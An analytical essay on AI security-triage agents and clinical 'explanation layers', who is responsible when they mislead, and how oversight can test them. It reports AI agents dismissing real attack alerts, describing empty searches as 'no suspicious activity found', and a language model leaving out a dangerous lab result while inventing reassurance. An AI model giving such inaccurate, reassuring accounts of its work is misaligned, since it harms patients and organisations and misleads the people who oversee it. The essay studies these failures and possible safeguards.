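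Other vendors divide the work in similar ways. CrowdStrike's agent closes low-risk alerts by itself, according to Kowatek's *CrowdStrike’s AI slashes manual triage by over 40 hours a week*. *Intezer adds automated response workflows to AI SOC* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Intezer's customers can have the system close an alert or disconnect a computer from the network as soon as it reaches a verdict. Google's agent supports closing alerts too, but TechInformed notes that Google keeps analysts in control of "critical, high-impact actions". Wrongly closing an alert can be the most harmful mistake an agent makes, though closing one may not look like a high-impact action because nothing visibly happens.

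*Elastic launches AlertZero AI workers for SoC teams* (Daws, 2026) describes Elastic's AlertZero, which is still in preview, as investigating alerts and proposing responses with supporting evidence. Elastic says it wants only validated threats to reach analysts (SiliconANGLE, *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC*, 2026). *Elastic's Agentic SOC* (Security Arsenal, 2026) reports that Elastic's own security team already clears most alerts with a single click. Those analysts formally make the decision, but clicking takes much less time than investigating.

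Vendors often justify this automation by the speed of attacks. Microsoft (2026) describes a recent phishing campaign that took 85 minutes, compared with about fourteen days for a similar one a year ago. That speed is a good reason to act quickly on malicious verdicts, but a weaker reason to close alerts with benign verdicts before an analyst sees them, except that doing so frees analysts for urgent work.

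The vendors' performance claims measure quite different things:

| Product | Claim | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's phishing agent | Microsoft: "6.5 times more malicious alerts" than analysts alone | Malicious emails found per minute of analyst time in Bono's trial |
| Google's agent | TechInformed: 60 seconds instead of 30 minutes, with over 5 million alerts investigated | Speed and volume |
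| CrowdStrike's agent | Kowatek: over 98% accuracy | Triage decisions in CrowdStrike's own managed service |
| Elastic's internal system | Security Arsenal: 92% accuracy, up from about 60% | Triage by Elastic's own security team |

None of these figures is the share of real attacks that the agent closes. Microsoft's wording is also misleading, because the control group in its trial found 79% of the malicious emails, so no agent could have found 6.5 times as many. Bono estimates that about 83% of the gain in speed came from analysts not having to review emails marked harmless, and only 17% from the verdicts and explanations. Stellar Cyber advertises 99.7% accuracy, slightly less than a program that closed every alert would score in the hypothetical centre.

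A customer can't easily check for missed attacks either. Microsoft's dashboard for its phishing agent shows how many incidents the agent has handled, how long triage took, and how many alerts it classified as true or false positives. If the agent mistakes an attack for a false alarm and closes it, the dashboard counts that attack along with the real false alarms.

### Tests outside the vendors' own data

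Independent tests of these commercial agents are hard to find, but Tsegai and colleagues tested five common ways of building such agents. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network, including a multi-stage attack, and gave each agent 1,247 alerts to investigate, 225 of which came from the attack. All five agents used GPT-4.1 and could search the surrounding records.

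The best of the five agents dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst dismissed 70.2%. The published figures imply that the best agent still judged roughly 93% of all alerts correctly, so its overall accuracy would look good despite the attacks it missed.

The agents often treated an empty search result as a sign that an alert was harmless. One design dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched for the wrong thing, but the agent can easily report it in reassuring terms, such as "no related suspicious activity found". Four of the five designs also retrieved less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one, even though closing an alert may end the investigation permanently.

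Asking an agent to check its own work increased errors. One design corrected 25 wrong decisions but reversed 132 correct ones. Tsegai and colleagues got much better results by having a separate agent challenge each proposed verdict and another judge the dispute. Their system required stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed 3.1% of attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

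Newer models may investigate better than GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025. Nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning in one campaign, so a centre might miss many of them and still catch the intruder. The researchers also designed the improved system after studying failures on the same alerts they used to test it, so the results probably overstate how well it works. But the test does measure the error that the vendors' headline figures leave out. Vuksan (2026), in *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, similarly argues that agents should need stronger evidence before they close alerts. Even with a miss rate of 3.1%, the invented centre would close about four real attacks a week.

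## Who is responsible for the decision

When a security agent closes an alert about a real attack, or a reassuring narrative leads a doctor to delay treatment, people ask who is responsible. They may want to know who helped cause the harm, whose job it was to prevent it, who deserves blame, who has to pay, or who has to explain what happened. These can be different people. According to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in hospitals, people often conflate legal liability with the separate duties of clinicians, hospitals and vendors. In one example, radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed diagnoses.

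### One missed diagnosis

In another version of the example, the invented patient with a suspected infection still has a lactate of 4.2 and a predicted risk of death of 24%, but the narrative reads, "Most patients with this score survive. Her blood pressure is normal and there is no sign of shock." The doctor signs a plan to watch her overnight without opening the laboratory results. The patient gets antibiotics eight hours late, and her kidneys fail.

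One company made the predictive model, and the model's score was sound. Another sells the language model for general use. A third, the integrator, connected the two and wrote the prompt, instructing the language model to keep narratives short and avoid alarming language. The language model left out the lactate, although it was in the prompt, and added the remark about shock. The hospital, as deployer, bought the product and chose to display the narrative without the laboratory results beside it.

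| Kind of responsibility | What it asks | Who, in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal contribution | What made a difference to the outcome? | The choices of the doctor, the hospital and the integrator, and the language model's text |
| Duty attached to a role | Whose job was it to prevent this? | The doctor, who has to assess the patient, and the hospital, which has to choose and supervise its tools |
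| Moral blame | Who deserves criticism? | Perhaps mainly the integrator, if it knew that its prompt suppressed dangerous results |
| Legal liability | Who has to pay compensation or a penalty? | The hospital, the doctor or the integrator, depending on the country |
| Duty to give an account | Who has to explain this to the patient? | The doctor and the hospital, although the integrator holds the prompt |

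The language model is one of the causes of the decision, but nobody can sue it because, as *Artificial intelligence in primary care* points out, AI systems are not legal entities. Any kind of responsibility beyond causing the decision can therefore fall only on people or organisations.

*Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also separates final authority over a clinical decision from control, the ability to intervene on a particular output. The invented doctor clearly had final authority. Her share of the blame depends largely on how much control she had, which is harder to establish.

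### Is it fair to blame the doctor alone?

The argument in her defence has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person deserves blame for harm only if she had enough control over what caused it, and knew or should have known about the danger.
2. The doctor had little control over the narrative and little knowledge of how the language model produced it.
3. It is therefore unfair to blame her alone.

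The first premise matches how people usually judge each other. A driver is to blame for a crash caused by brake failure if he ignored a warning light, but not if the brakes failed without warning. The words "should have known" matter because a doctor may be to blame for not knowing what the narratives leave out if she never asked. The premise is also consistent with a minister resigning over the mistake of an official she has never met, because she is answering for her department. People can think she was right to resign without thinking she did anything wrong.

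The second premise is true. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) argue in *Artificial intelligence in health care* that clinicians have weaker control over the decisions AI systems reach and less understanding of how the systems reach them. But the doctor herself decided to wait, and she could have opened the laboratory results first. The argument therefore also needs the premise that having little control over the narrative gave her little control over her decision.

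In an experiment by Khanna and colleagues, medical students who had started with the right drug mostly abandoned it when an AI gave them wrong advice, and an explanation made this worse. Xu, Zhang and colleagues propose, as a hypothesis to test, that a ready-made narrative narrows the possibilities a doctor considers. Working conditions matter at least as much. A doctor who sees 24 patients in an eight-hour shift has 20 minutes for each and can easily read the laboratory results. With 80 patients, she has six minutes for each, including the examination.

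This conclusion doesn't clear the doctor, who could still deserve most of the blame if she had 20 minutes to look and never did.

She accepted the role, and that is a good reason for her to answer the patient's questions. It is a weaker reason to hold her responsible for the decision, because she may have accepted the role years before the hospital installed the explanation layer, and the workload is impossible whether or not she agreed to it.

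They can also reply that she could have checked this patient's results, but she didn't know that this was the patient to check. If the narratives leave out a dangerous result for one patient in 200 and each check takes three minutes, she would have to spend about ten hours checking to find one such omission. The objection is much stronger if every competent doctor looks for a high lactate in a suspected infection, because she then had a reason to open the results whatever was in the narrative.

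The most persuasive reply is that the hospital pays the doctor to use her own judgement. The patient expects an independent opinion, and a doctor who only passes on the narrative does not give one. This justifies blaming a doctor who has time to think but stops doing so. It also counts against a hospital that charges for her judgement but gives her no time to use it.

A more practical argument for blaming the signer is that it makes her careful. Liu and Wu tested a similar idea in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly assigned 96 licensed physicians to read different statements about how physicians and AI developers share responsibility. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw a diagnosis and rationale from GPT-5.2, and could then revise her diagnosis if it differed from the model's.

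| What physicians read about responsibility | Final diagnoses that were correct |
|---|---|
| No statement (control group) | 59.2% |
| The physician bears full responsibility | 59.6% |
| The physician and the developers share it equally | 49.6% |
| Responsibility is dynamic, with cues when physician and AI disagree | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference to physicians' accuracy. Equal sharing may have made them less accurate, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The dynamic version clearly helped, although the cues may have worked just by making physicians think again. The groups had only 24 members each, and a statement on a screen is a much weaker threat than a lawsuit. The physicians also made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, unlike the invented doctor. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that a hospital can make its doctors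 more accurate just by telling them they are fully responsible.

### How blame goes missing or lands on the wrong person

If the doctor deserves only part of the blame, there may be no one who deserves the rest. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns cannot, in principle, predict everything it will do, so they lack the control that fair blame requires, and that the machine can't be blamed instead.

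This argument may not excuse the integrator, which couldn't have predicted what the language model would write about this patient but could have predicted that some narratives would leave out dangerous results. At a rate of one in 200, about 50 of every 10,000 patients would get such a narrative. A company that can foresee this and sells the product without a safeguard is taking a risk with other people's health and can deserve blame for that. Matthias's gap exists only for failures that nobody could reasonably have anticipated or tested for.

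Even when every failure has a human source, so many people may have contributed that it is hard to identify who is morally responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described this difficulty in government decisions in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980) and called it the problem of many hands. He rejected the easy solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the whole group. He argued that individuals can still be responsible for their own contributions, and that the presence of other contributors doesn't excuse them.

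His answer works well for the integrator's prompt, which was one company's choice. It works less well if every contribution was reasonable. Doctors may have wanted shorter narratives, the hospital may have moved the laboratory results to reduce clutter, and the language model may have passed every test anyone thought to run. No single choice would then deserve much blame, but somebody should still have examined how the choices worked together. That duty should be assigned in advance, because looking for someone to blame afterwards won't establish whose duty it was.

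People can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest operator can be blamed for a failure over which they had limited control, and that this protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. The invented doctor is in a similar position, because her signature is on the plan and the prompt is not in the patient's record.

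However, operators sometimes do make serious mistakes. Calling the doctor a moral crumple zone assumes, but doesn't show, that she had little control. An investigator has to find out how much time she had and what was on her screen.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions, tracking and tracing, that must hold for people to remain in control. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. In the invented case, tracking failed because the high lactate should have made the narrative more urgent but didn't. Tracing means that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person, in design or in use, who understands what the system can do and accepts responsibility for its effects.

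These conditions are a better test than whether a human approved the output, because the doctor's approval satisfies neither. But it is not obvious whose reasons the system should track. A hospital short of beds might prefer calmer narratives than its patients would. The tracing condition is also too easy to satisfy if one well-informed engineer is enough, since she may be far from the hospital and have no power to stop it from using the product.

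### The case against each party

The case against the signer is that she was the last person who could have stopped the mistake and the only one who had met the patient. She also had access to the evidence that the narrative left out.

The hospital chose the product, the screen layout and the number of patients per doctor. It is also the only party that can see what happened to thousands of patients after doctors read the narratives, so it can spot a pattern in omissions that a single doctor might take for bad luck. It also can't rely on its doctors to catch errors indefinitely. Gitau (2026) warns in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that pathologists who hand routine work to an AI may gradually lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes. In the hospital's defence, it can't inspect the language model, and the integrator may have assured it that the product was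 safe. But deployers sometimes rely on vendors too much. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* lists "That is the vendor's job" among deployers' common misconceptions.

The integrator wrote the instruction to avoid alarming language. Only the integrator knew exactly what output the predictive model sent and what the language model was supposed to do with that output. It could have run the prompt on a thousand old cases and compared each narrative with the patient's results. Its best defence is that the hospital asked for short, calm narratives and never reported what happened to the patients.

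The language-model provider sold a model that can write "there is no sign of shock" when the prompt contains evidence of shock. Such errors could affect every customer, and the provider can reduce them for all customers at once. But the provider sells a general-purpose model, never saw the hospital's display, and may have warned customers not to use the model for medical decisions.

The maker of the predictive model bears little responsibility here, because the score was sound. It would bear much more if the score had been misleading, as with the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* reports that researchers at one medical centre found an area under the curve of 0.63 for the model, compared with a reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts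 for 18% of all hospital patients. The finding alone created no specific duty for the manufacturer or the hospitals to respond by a deadline, although the manufacturer later replaced the model. If a language model had explained these scores, it could have given doctors fluent reasons not to worry about the patients the sepsis model missed.

A maker can also cause problems by improving its model. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a hospital where one system scores patients before surgery and another uses that score to set the sensitivity of its ward alarms. If the first vendor recalibrates its model to be more accurate for elderly patients, the alarms may become less reliable, although nobody has changed them. The same could happen to an explanation layer. If the prompt tells the language model to call any score above 0.20 "high", recalibration changes which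 patients' scores are called high.

### Who could have prevented the error most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost, because this gives them a reason to prevent the next one. In *Rules for high risk AI systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr similarly wants responsibility to fall on "the actors best placed to manage risk".

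With invented figures, here is how the parties might compare for 10,000 patients, 50 of whom get a narrative that omits a dangerous result:

| Safeguard | Who would do it | Hours of work | Omissions caught | Hours per omission caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the laboratory results for every patient | Doctors | 500 | 45 | 11 |
| Display abnormal results beside the narrative | Hospital | 40 | 40 | 1 |
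| Have ordinary code reject any narrative that omits a critical result | Integrator | 16 | 48 | 0.3 |
| Retrain the language model | Language-model provider | 2,000 | 25 | 80 |

The table leaves out the maker of the predictive model because a better score wouldn't have helped. The figure for doctors is probably too high, since they have other reasons to open the results. Even so, the integrator could have prevented this error with a small fraction of the effort doctors would need. The ranking depends on the error. If the score were out of date, the model's maker or the hospital could fix it with the least effort, and if doctors had no time to read anything, only the hospital could help.

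If a company can prevent an error at the lowest cost, that is a reason to give it the duty to do so and to make sure it hears about errors. This alone doesn't make the company blameworthy, because it may not have known about the problem. Everyone else should also keep their duties, because a code check that catches 48 of 50 omissions leaves two, and a doctor may be the only person who can catch those.

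### Duties under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it and put it through an assessment before selling it. The provider is the party responsible for the whole system, which may not be the company that supplies the language model. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another company can become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

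Changing the purpose is the route to becoming a provider that is most relevant to an explanation layer. In Schnurr's example, a company sends CVs to a general-purpose system with an engineered prompt and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk recruiting tool, even though it hasn't altered the system technically. An integrator that wraps a language model in a prompt for assessing loan applicants would probably be in the same position, as would a bank that wrote the prompt itself. Neither would become the provider of the language model, because that takes a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

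The position is less clear when no dedicated product is involved. Schnurr finds it uncertain whether a company becomes a provider when staff use its general assistant to summarise CVs but rank the candidates themselves. The same uncertainty arises when a loan officer pastes a credit score into a general assistant and asks what it means.

Since July 2026, Article 25 has set out more specifically what the original provider must give the new one: technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, and a language-model company could easily put that in its terms. Another paragraph requires anyone who supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and assistance that the system's provider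 needs. That paragraph has no such exception, so an integrator may still be able to get the information.

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* lists separate duties for deployers. They must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A hospital that gives each doctor six minutes per patient would struggle to argue that it provides that support.

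None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, and National Law Review reports that the start date for the rules on credit assessment and other listed uses moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*, the date is 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk under EU product law, which includes medical devices. A pipeline in an emergency department could fall into either group, because emergency triage is also one of the Act's listed uses. Refused borrowers will probably also have to wait until December 2027 for their right to an explanation under Article 86.

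### Who pays

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) is due to apply to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

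The hypothetical patient could therefore claim against the integrator if the explanation layer was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The integrator couldn't reduce what it owes her because the doctor should have checked, since a third party's mistake doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the victim. She wouldn't have to argue over who was more at fault, because the companies and the hospital can settle that among themselves under national law. The language-model provider could also be liable if its model was a defective component that made the whole product defective.

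The integrator might argue that the narrative is only information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. The patient's better argument is that the software that generated the narrative is defective. It is uncertain how courts will treat these arguments.

The directive offers little help in lending or security. It covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. A wrongly refused loan usually causes only financial loss, which the directive doesn't cover, so the applicant would have to rely on credit, discrimination or data protection law. A company whose triage agent closed an alert about a real attack can't use the directive either, because only natural persons can claim. It would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

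Clinicians' liability comes mainly from national negligence law. In general, a patient has to show that her doctor's care fell below a reasonable professional standard and that this caused her injury. The invented doctor is vulnerable to such a claim because a court could well find that a reasonable doctor checks the lactate of a patient with a suspected infection. The hospital may have to pay as the doctor's employer, even if the court doesn't think the hospital itself did anything wrong.

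The standard may be harder to apply when the record contains no obvious warning. *Toward an Ecologically Valid Conceptual Framework for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes clinicians as liable if they follow AI advice that harms a patient, and also if they depart from standard protocols. Their safest course is then to follow the AI only when it agrees with both their own judgement and the protocol, which removes much of the AI's value. Reasonable practice can also change. If most careful doctors come to rely on narratives, relying on one will be easier to defend, and ignoring one may become risky.

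### Doubts about the human in the loop

Financial regulators have begun to question how much responsibility they can attach to a person who reviews outputs. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, think retaining overall accountability is more important than having a person review outputs. In her June speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, similarly doubted that firms could realistically have a person check everything an AI agent does, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

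Breeden was discussing AI agents that act on their own, which are a harder problem than a narrative that someone reads before deciding, but the same shortage of time affects both. If a bank knows that its officers can't properly review every memo, it shouldn't treat their signatures as its main safeguard. A board that is responsible for everything may not notice a particular prompt, so overall accountability works only if people further down have specific duties.

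### Explaining a decision without the evidence

A party that owes an explanation may be unable to give one. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, prompt, configuration or thresholds that shaped a particular result. These may belong to several suppliers, and a supplier can update its model at any time.

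Suppose the invented patient asks the hospital why the narrative didn't mention her lactate. The hospital has the narrative and the score, but the integrator has since rewritten the prompt without keeping the old one, and the provider has replaced the language model. Nobody can tell whether the instruction about alarming language caused the omission or the old model would have made it anyway. The hospital can't give a full account, and the integrator and the provider can each blame the other. Under the new product liability rules, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it doesn't, but the court can't recover a prompt that nobody saved. The later discussion of oversight covers what deployers should log.

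### Naming people in advance

Mourão and Juliasse (2026), in *Accountability for large language models in health care*, call the wider problem an "accountability vacuum", in which a language model contributes to harm and nobody has settled beforehand who is responsible. In their example, a patient follows a chatbot's triage advice and is diagnosed too late. The clinician didn't write the advice, the institution approved the chatbot for a less risky purpose, and the vendor disclaims clinical liability, so all three have a plausible defence.

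The law still applies in a responsibility "vacuum", although the word may suggest otherwise. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, uses the same term to mean gaps in how people assign responsibilities and carry them out. The clinicians interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* similarly thought that AI made responsibility harder to locate, but not that responsibility disappeared.

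Mourão and Juliasse propose that a hospital should let a language model influence care only if the evidence matches the clinical risk, the people overseeing it have enough time and authority to do so effectively, and somebody is already responsible for each foreseeable failure. They find the current evidence thin. Of 4,609 clinical studies in one review, 1,048 used real patient data and only 19 were prospective randomised trials.

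The hospital would record its answers in a charter before using the system. The charter for a triage chatbot might make a safety officer at the vendor responsible for the model's performance and for announcing version changes. The deputy medical director would be responsible for approving the intended use, and the head of emergency services for overriding bad advice and reporting incidents. The hospital would have to suspend the chatbot within one working day of a single especially serious underestimate of urgency, or of confirming that the chatbot had underestimated the urgency of too many cases two months in a row.

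This is more specific than the AI Act, which doesn't require a hospital to name an owner for each way a particular system can fail. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* makes a similar proposal, with documents that also cover the handoffs between developers, integrators and hospitals. Covering handoffs is particularly important in a stacked pipeline, where information can be lost between two companies' products, as the invented patient's lactate value was.

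No hospital has tested the charter yet, and Mourão and Juliasse probably expect too much when they write that it would have prevented staff from using the chatbot beyond its approved purpose. A charter can forbid such use, but someone still has to notice it. A charter can also create new crumple zones. If it makes the head of emergency services responsible for misleading narratives but only the integrator can change the prompt, she will take the blame for a failure she cannot fix.

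## How oversight can account for the explanation

Testing a hospital's predictive model and its language model separately does not show what decisions doctors make when they use the two together, because neither test involves a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. Validating the predictive model shows how well its scores rank patients. Testing the language model shows whether its narratives read well and match the attributions.

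Good results on the language test can be misleading. In an earlier study, Lukassen and colleagues had language models grade 660 narratives about predictions, and average grades reached 4.0 to 4.8 out of 5. But narratives from the best-scoring set-up did not significantly improve accuracy when they were used to explain the household electricity predictions. The researchers recommend testing unusual inputs before launch, because a narrative that makes no difference in ordinary cases can still do harm in unusual ones.

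Testing a model's summaries also provides little evidence about the quality of its advice. *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) treats summarising records and recommending care as separate levels that need different evidence. A hospital that tests its explanation layer as a summariser and later lets it recommend treatment has to test it again.

### Running a narrative swap test

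A deployer can measure the text's influence with a narrative swap test, which changes the narrative but not the case or the score. Old cases are the safest because nobody's treatment depends on the answers. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied 19 veterinary radiologists using X-rays of dogs from past examinations, with approval from an ethics board. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, used six written cases based on real patients. They removed identifying details and chose unpublished cases so that the language model couldn't have learned the answers in training.

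The sample should include ordinary cases, difficult ones and some in which the score is known to be wrong. Fogliato and colleagues deliberately included many X-rays on which experts had disagreed. Including many difficult cases makes an effect easier to detect but can make it look more common than it is in daily work, so a deployer should report the results for those cases separately.

The two texts can differ in tone, order, a caveat or a recommendation. Marusich and colleagues used extremely persuasive wording in their first experiment because they wanted the strongest possible effect before studying finer differences. A deployer can start the same way. If doctors respond to the extreme texts, the deployer can then have the explanation layer write, say, 20 narratives for each case and compare how doctors respond to the most and least worrying accurate ones. This shows how much the layer's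 normal variation affects doctors' responses.

A test of oversight should use the people who will use the system, working at their usual speed and with their usual screens. They also need time to form a realistic level of trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A test that used only senior staff would therefore probably underestimate the system's influence on everyone else.

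Once the system is in use, a hospital can't give patients' doctors a text that it believes is worse. With ethics approval, it can randomly assign doctors to one of two wordings that it considers equally good, or compare doctors who receive the text with doctors who don't. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial that compared physicians who had a chatbot's help with physicians who didn't. The researchers tested whether a classifier could tell the two groups' notes apart, and it did little better than chance. They call this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. The result is a reason not to assume that text always has a large influence, but a classifier looks for systematic differences and could miss a few changed diagnoses scattered among many ordinary notes.

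### Reading the result

Suppose a hospital shows each of 400 old cases to two doctors, giving one doctor an urgent narrative and the other a reassuring one. The doctors make different decisions in 48 cases.

share of changed decisions = 48 / 400 = 12%

standard error = √(0.12 × 0.88 / 400) = 1.62 percentage points

95% interval = 12 ± 1.96 × 1.62 = 8.8% to 15.2%

Two doctors can also disagree after reading the same text, so the hospital should give some pairs identical narratives. If those pairs disagree in 5% of cases, the wording accounts for only about 7 of the 12 points. The interval assumes that the cases are independent. If ten pairs of doctors read 40 cases each, a single suggestible doctor could produce many of the changes. Even a correlation of 0.05 between a pair's cases would widen the interval to about 6.5% to 17.5%. Recruiting more doctors therefore helps more than giving the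 same doctors more cases.

The deployer's response should depend on how many decisions the wording changes, beyond ordinary disagreement, and on which decisions those are. If it changes 2% of decisions, the hospital can keep using the explanation layer, but someone should read every changed case, which means 200 patients a year in a hospital that sees 10,000. If most of the changes are delays in treating sepsis, the fault is dangerous and the hospital needs to fix it before continuing.

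At 12%, the wording affects 1,200 decisions a year, and the hospital should stop treating the layer as only an explanation. It should find out which features of the text change decisions, restrict them and repeat the test. Because these are old cases, a panel of experts who know the outcomes can judge which decision was better. If the urgent text led to the better decision in 40 of the 48 cases, the hospital has good reason to change the standard wording rather than remove the text.

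At 40%, the text is a major part of how the hospital decides. The hospital should withdraw the text and show doctors only the score and the record until it has validated the score and text together, as it would validate any system that recommends treatment. These cut-offs are a matter of judgement. A lender might tolerate more influence from the text over which document to request than over whether to refuse a loan.

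### Deciding before reading

The most direct remedy is to have people record a decision before they see the language model's explanation. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept its advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca et al. (2021) tested three such designs with 199 people. Participants relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but the designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

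Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that forcing also makes people follow correct advice less often, which can cancel out the gain. Fogliato and colleagues found this pattern among the veterinary radiologists. Those who answered first agreed less with the AI whether it was right or wrong, and they rarely changed their answers, although the AI was more accurate than they were. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

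In a trial with 70 clinicians, Everett and colleagues compared answering before consulting a customised version of GPT-4 with consulting it first. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they answered first and 85% when they consulted the AI first. The difference between the last two was not significant overall, but clinicians who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Asking clinicians to form their own view first can therefore lower their scores when the AI's advice is good.

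Even so, a record of clinicians' first answers is needed to count how often the AI improves their decisions and how often it makes them worse. In the same trial, decisions on diagnosis and next steps improved in 36% of cases after clinicians consulted the AI and got worse in 8%. A hospital could require a first answer only for decisions that are hard to reverse and for a random sample of the rest.

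The system must keep the clinician's first answer out of the language model's prompt, because the model may repeat that answer confidently and the clinician may mistake it for a second opinion. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases and found that the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI did. The clinician's view sometimes influenced the model even when the model was instructed to disregard it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) studies the same problem by giving a model each case alone, with an expert's opinion, or with a poor opinion.

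### Changing what the reader sees

Another option is to show the score and its uncertainty before the narrative. For the invented patient, the screen might display "24%, plausible range 17% to 33%" and a warning that her lactate result is six hours old. Lukassen and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a separate warning when a case looks unlike the training data, since a narrative can't easily obscure a warning the reader has already seen. Reading this information takes only a few seconds, but the builders need a predictive model with a reliable measure of uncertainty, and doctors would learn to ignore the warnings if there were too many.

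Fixed templates and vocabulary limit how much the tone can vary. A hospital might define "high" as a risk above 20%, require the number to appear beside the word, and always list the three largest attributions in order. The evidence for this is indirect. Ye and colleagues report that small changes in a prompt's format can shift a model's output, and that careful templates and a conservative tone reduce such biases but don't reliably remove them. Templates also make the prose stiffer and unable to adapt to unusual cases. If the template is strict enough, ordinary software can fill it in without a language model.

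A ban on recommendations removes what may be the most influential sentence in a narrative. In the experiments with MIT Solve's evaluators and with medical students, the recommendation influenced people much more than the explanation did. A ban is easy to enforce because software can reject narratives that contain phrases such as "start antibiotics". But it also removes good advice, and a narrative that describes "possible early shock" still implies treatment. A hospital that bans recommendations should therefore run the swap test on the remaining text.

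The explanation layer can also present arguments for both sides. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes "evaluative AI", which gives the evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one. Chappidi and colleagues review several related designs, with mixed results. In one study, explaining every option made people rely less on incorrect explanations, but the language model often struggled to produce accurate counterarguments. In another, groups decided more accurately when a language model played devil's advocate against an AI's recommendation. When the model challenged the group's majority view instead, it had little effect on how well the group used the AI, and people who felt challenged were less willing to discuss the question.

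Arguments for both sides take longer to read and can create a false balance. If a patient's risk is 95%, giving reassurance as much space as warning misrepresents the evidence. The score should stay beside the arguments, and the explaining model should be allowed to report that it found no good argument for one side.

### Checking narratives and decisions

Automatic faithfulness checks, including systems in which one model criticises another's narrative, catch narratives that reverse a factor's influence or rank factors wrongly before anyone reads them. These checks add computing costs and some delay but take none of the doctor's time, so a deployer has little reason to skip them. They can't replace a test on readers, though, because the narratives about corrupted electricity data were faithful and still reassured the judges. Ye and colleagues warn that measures of overlapping wording are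 only weakly related to factual accuracy, and that language models used as graders can favour long answers or their own style. They recommend regular spot checks by people.

Blind review checks the decisions themselves. A second doctor decides a random sample of current cases without seeing the narrative or the first doctor's decision. If the two disagree, the hospital can still reconsider the patient's treatment. In Microsoft's phishing trial, a planted "harmless" verdict made analysts miss many more malicious emails, which suggests why the reviewer should not see the narrative.

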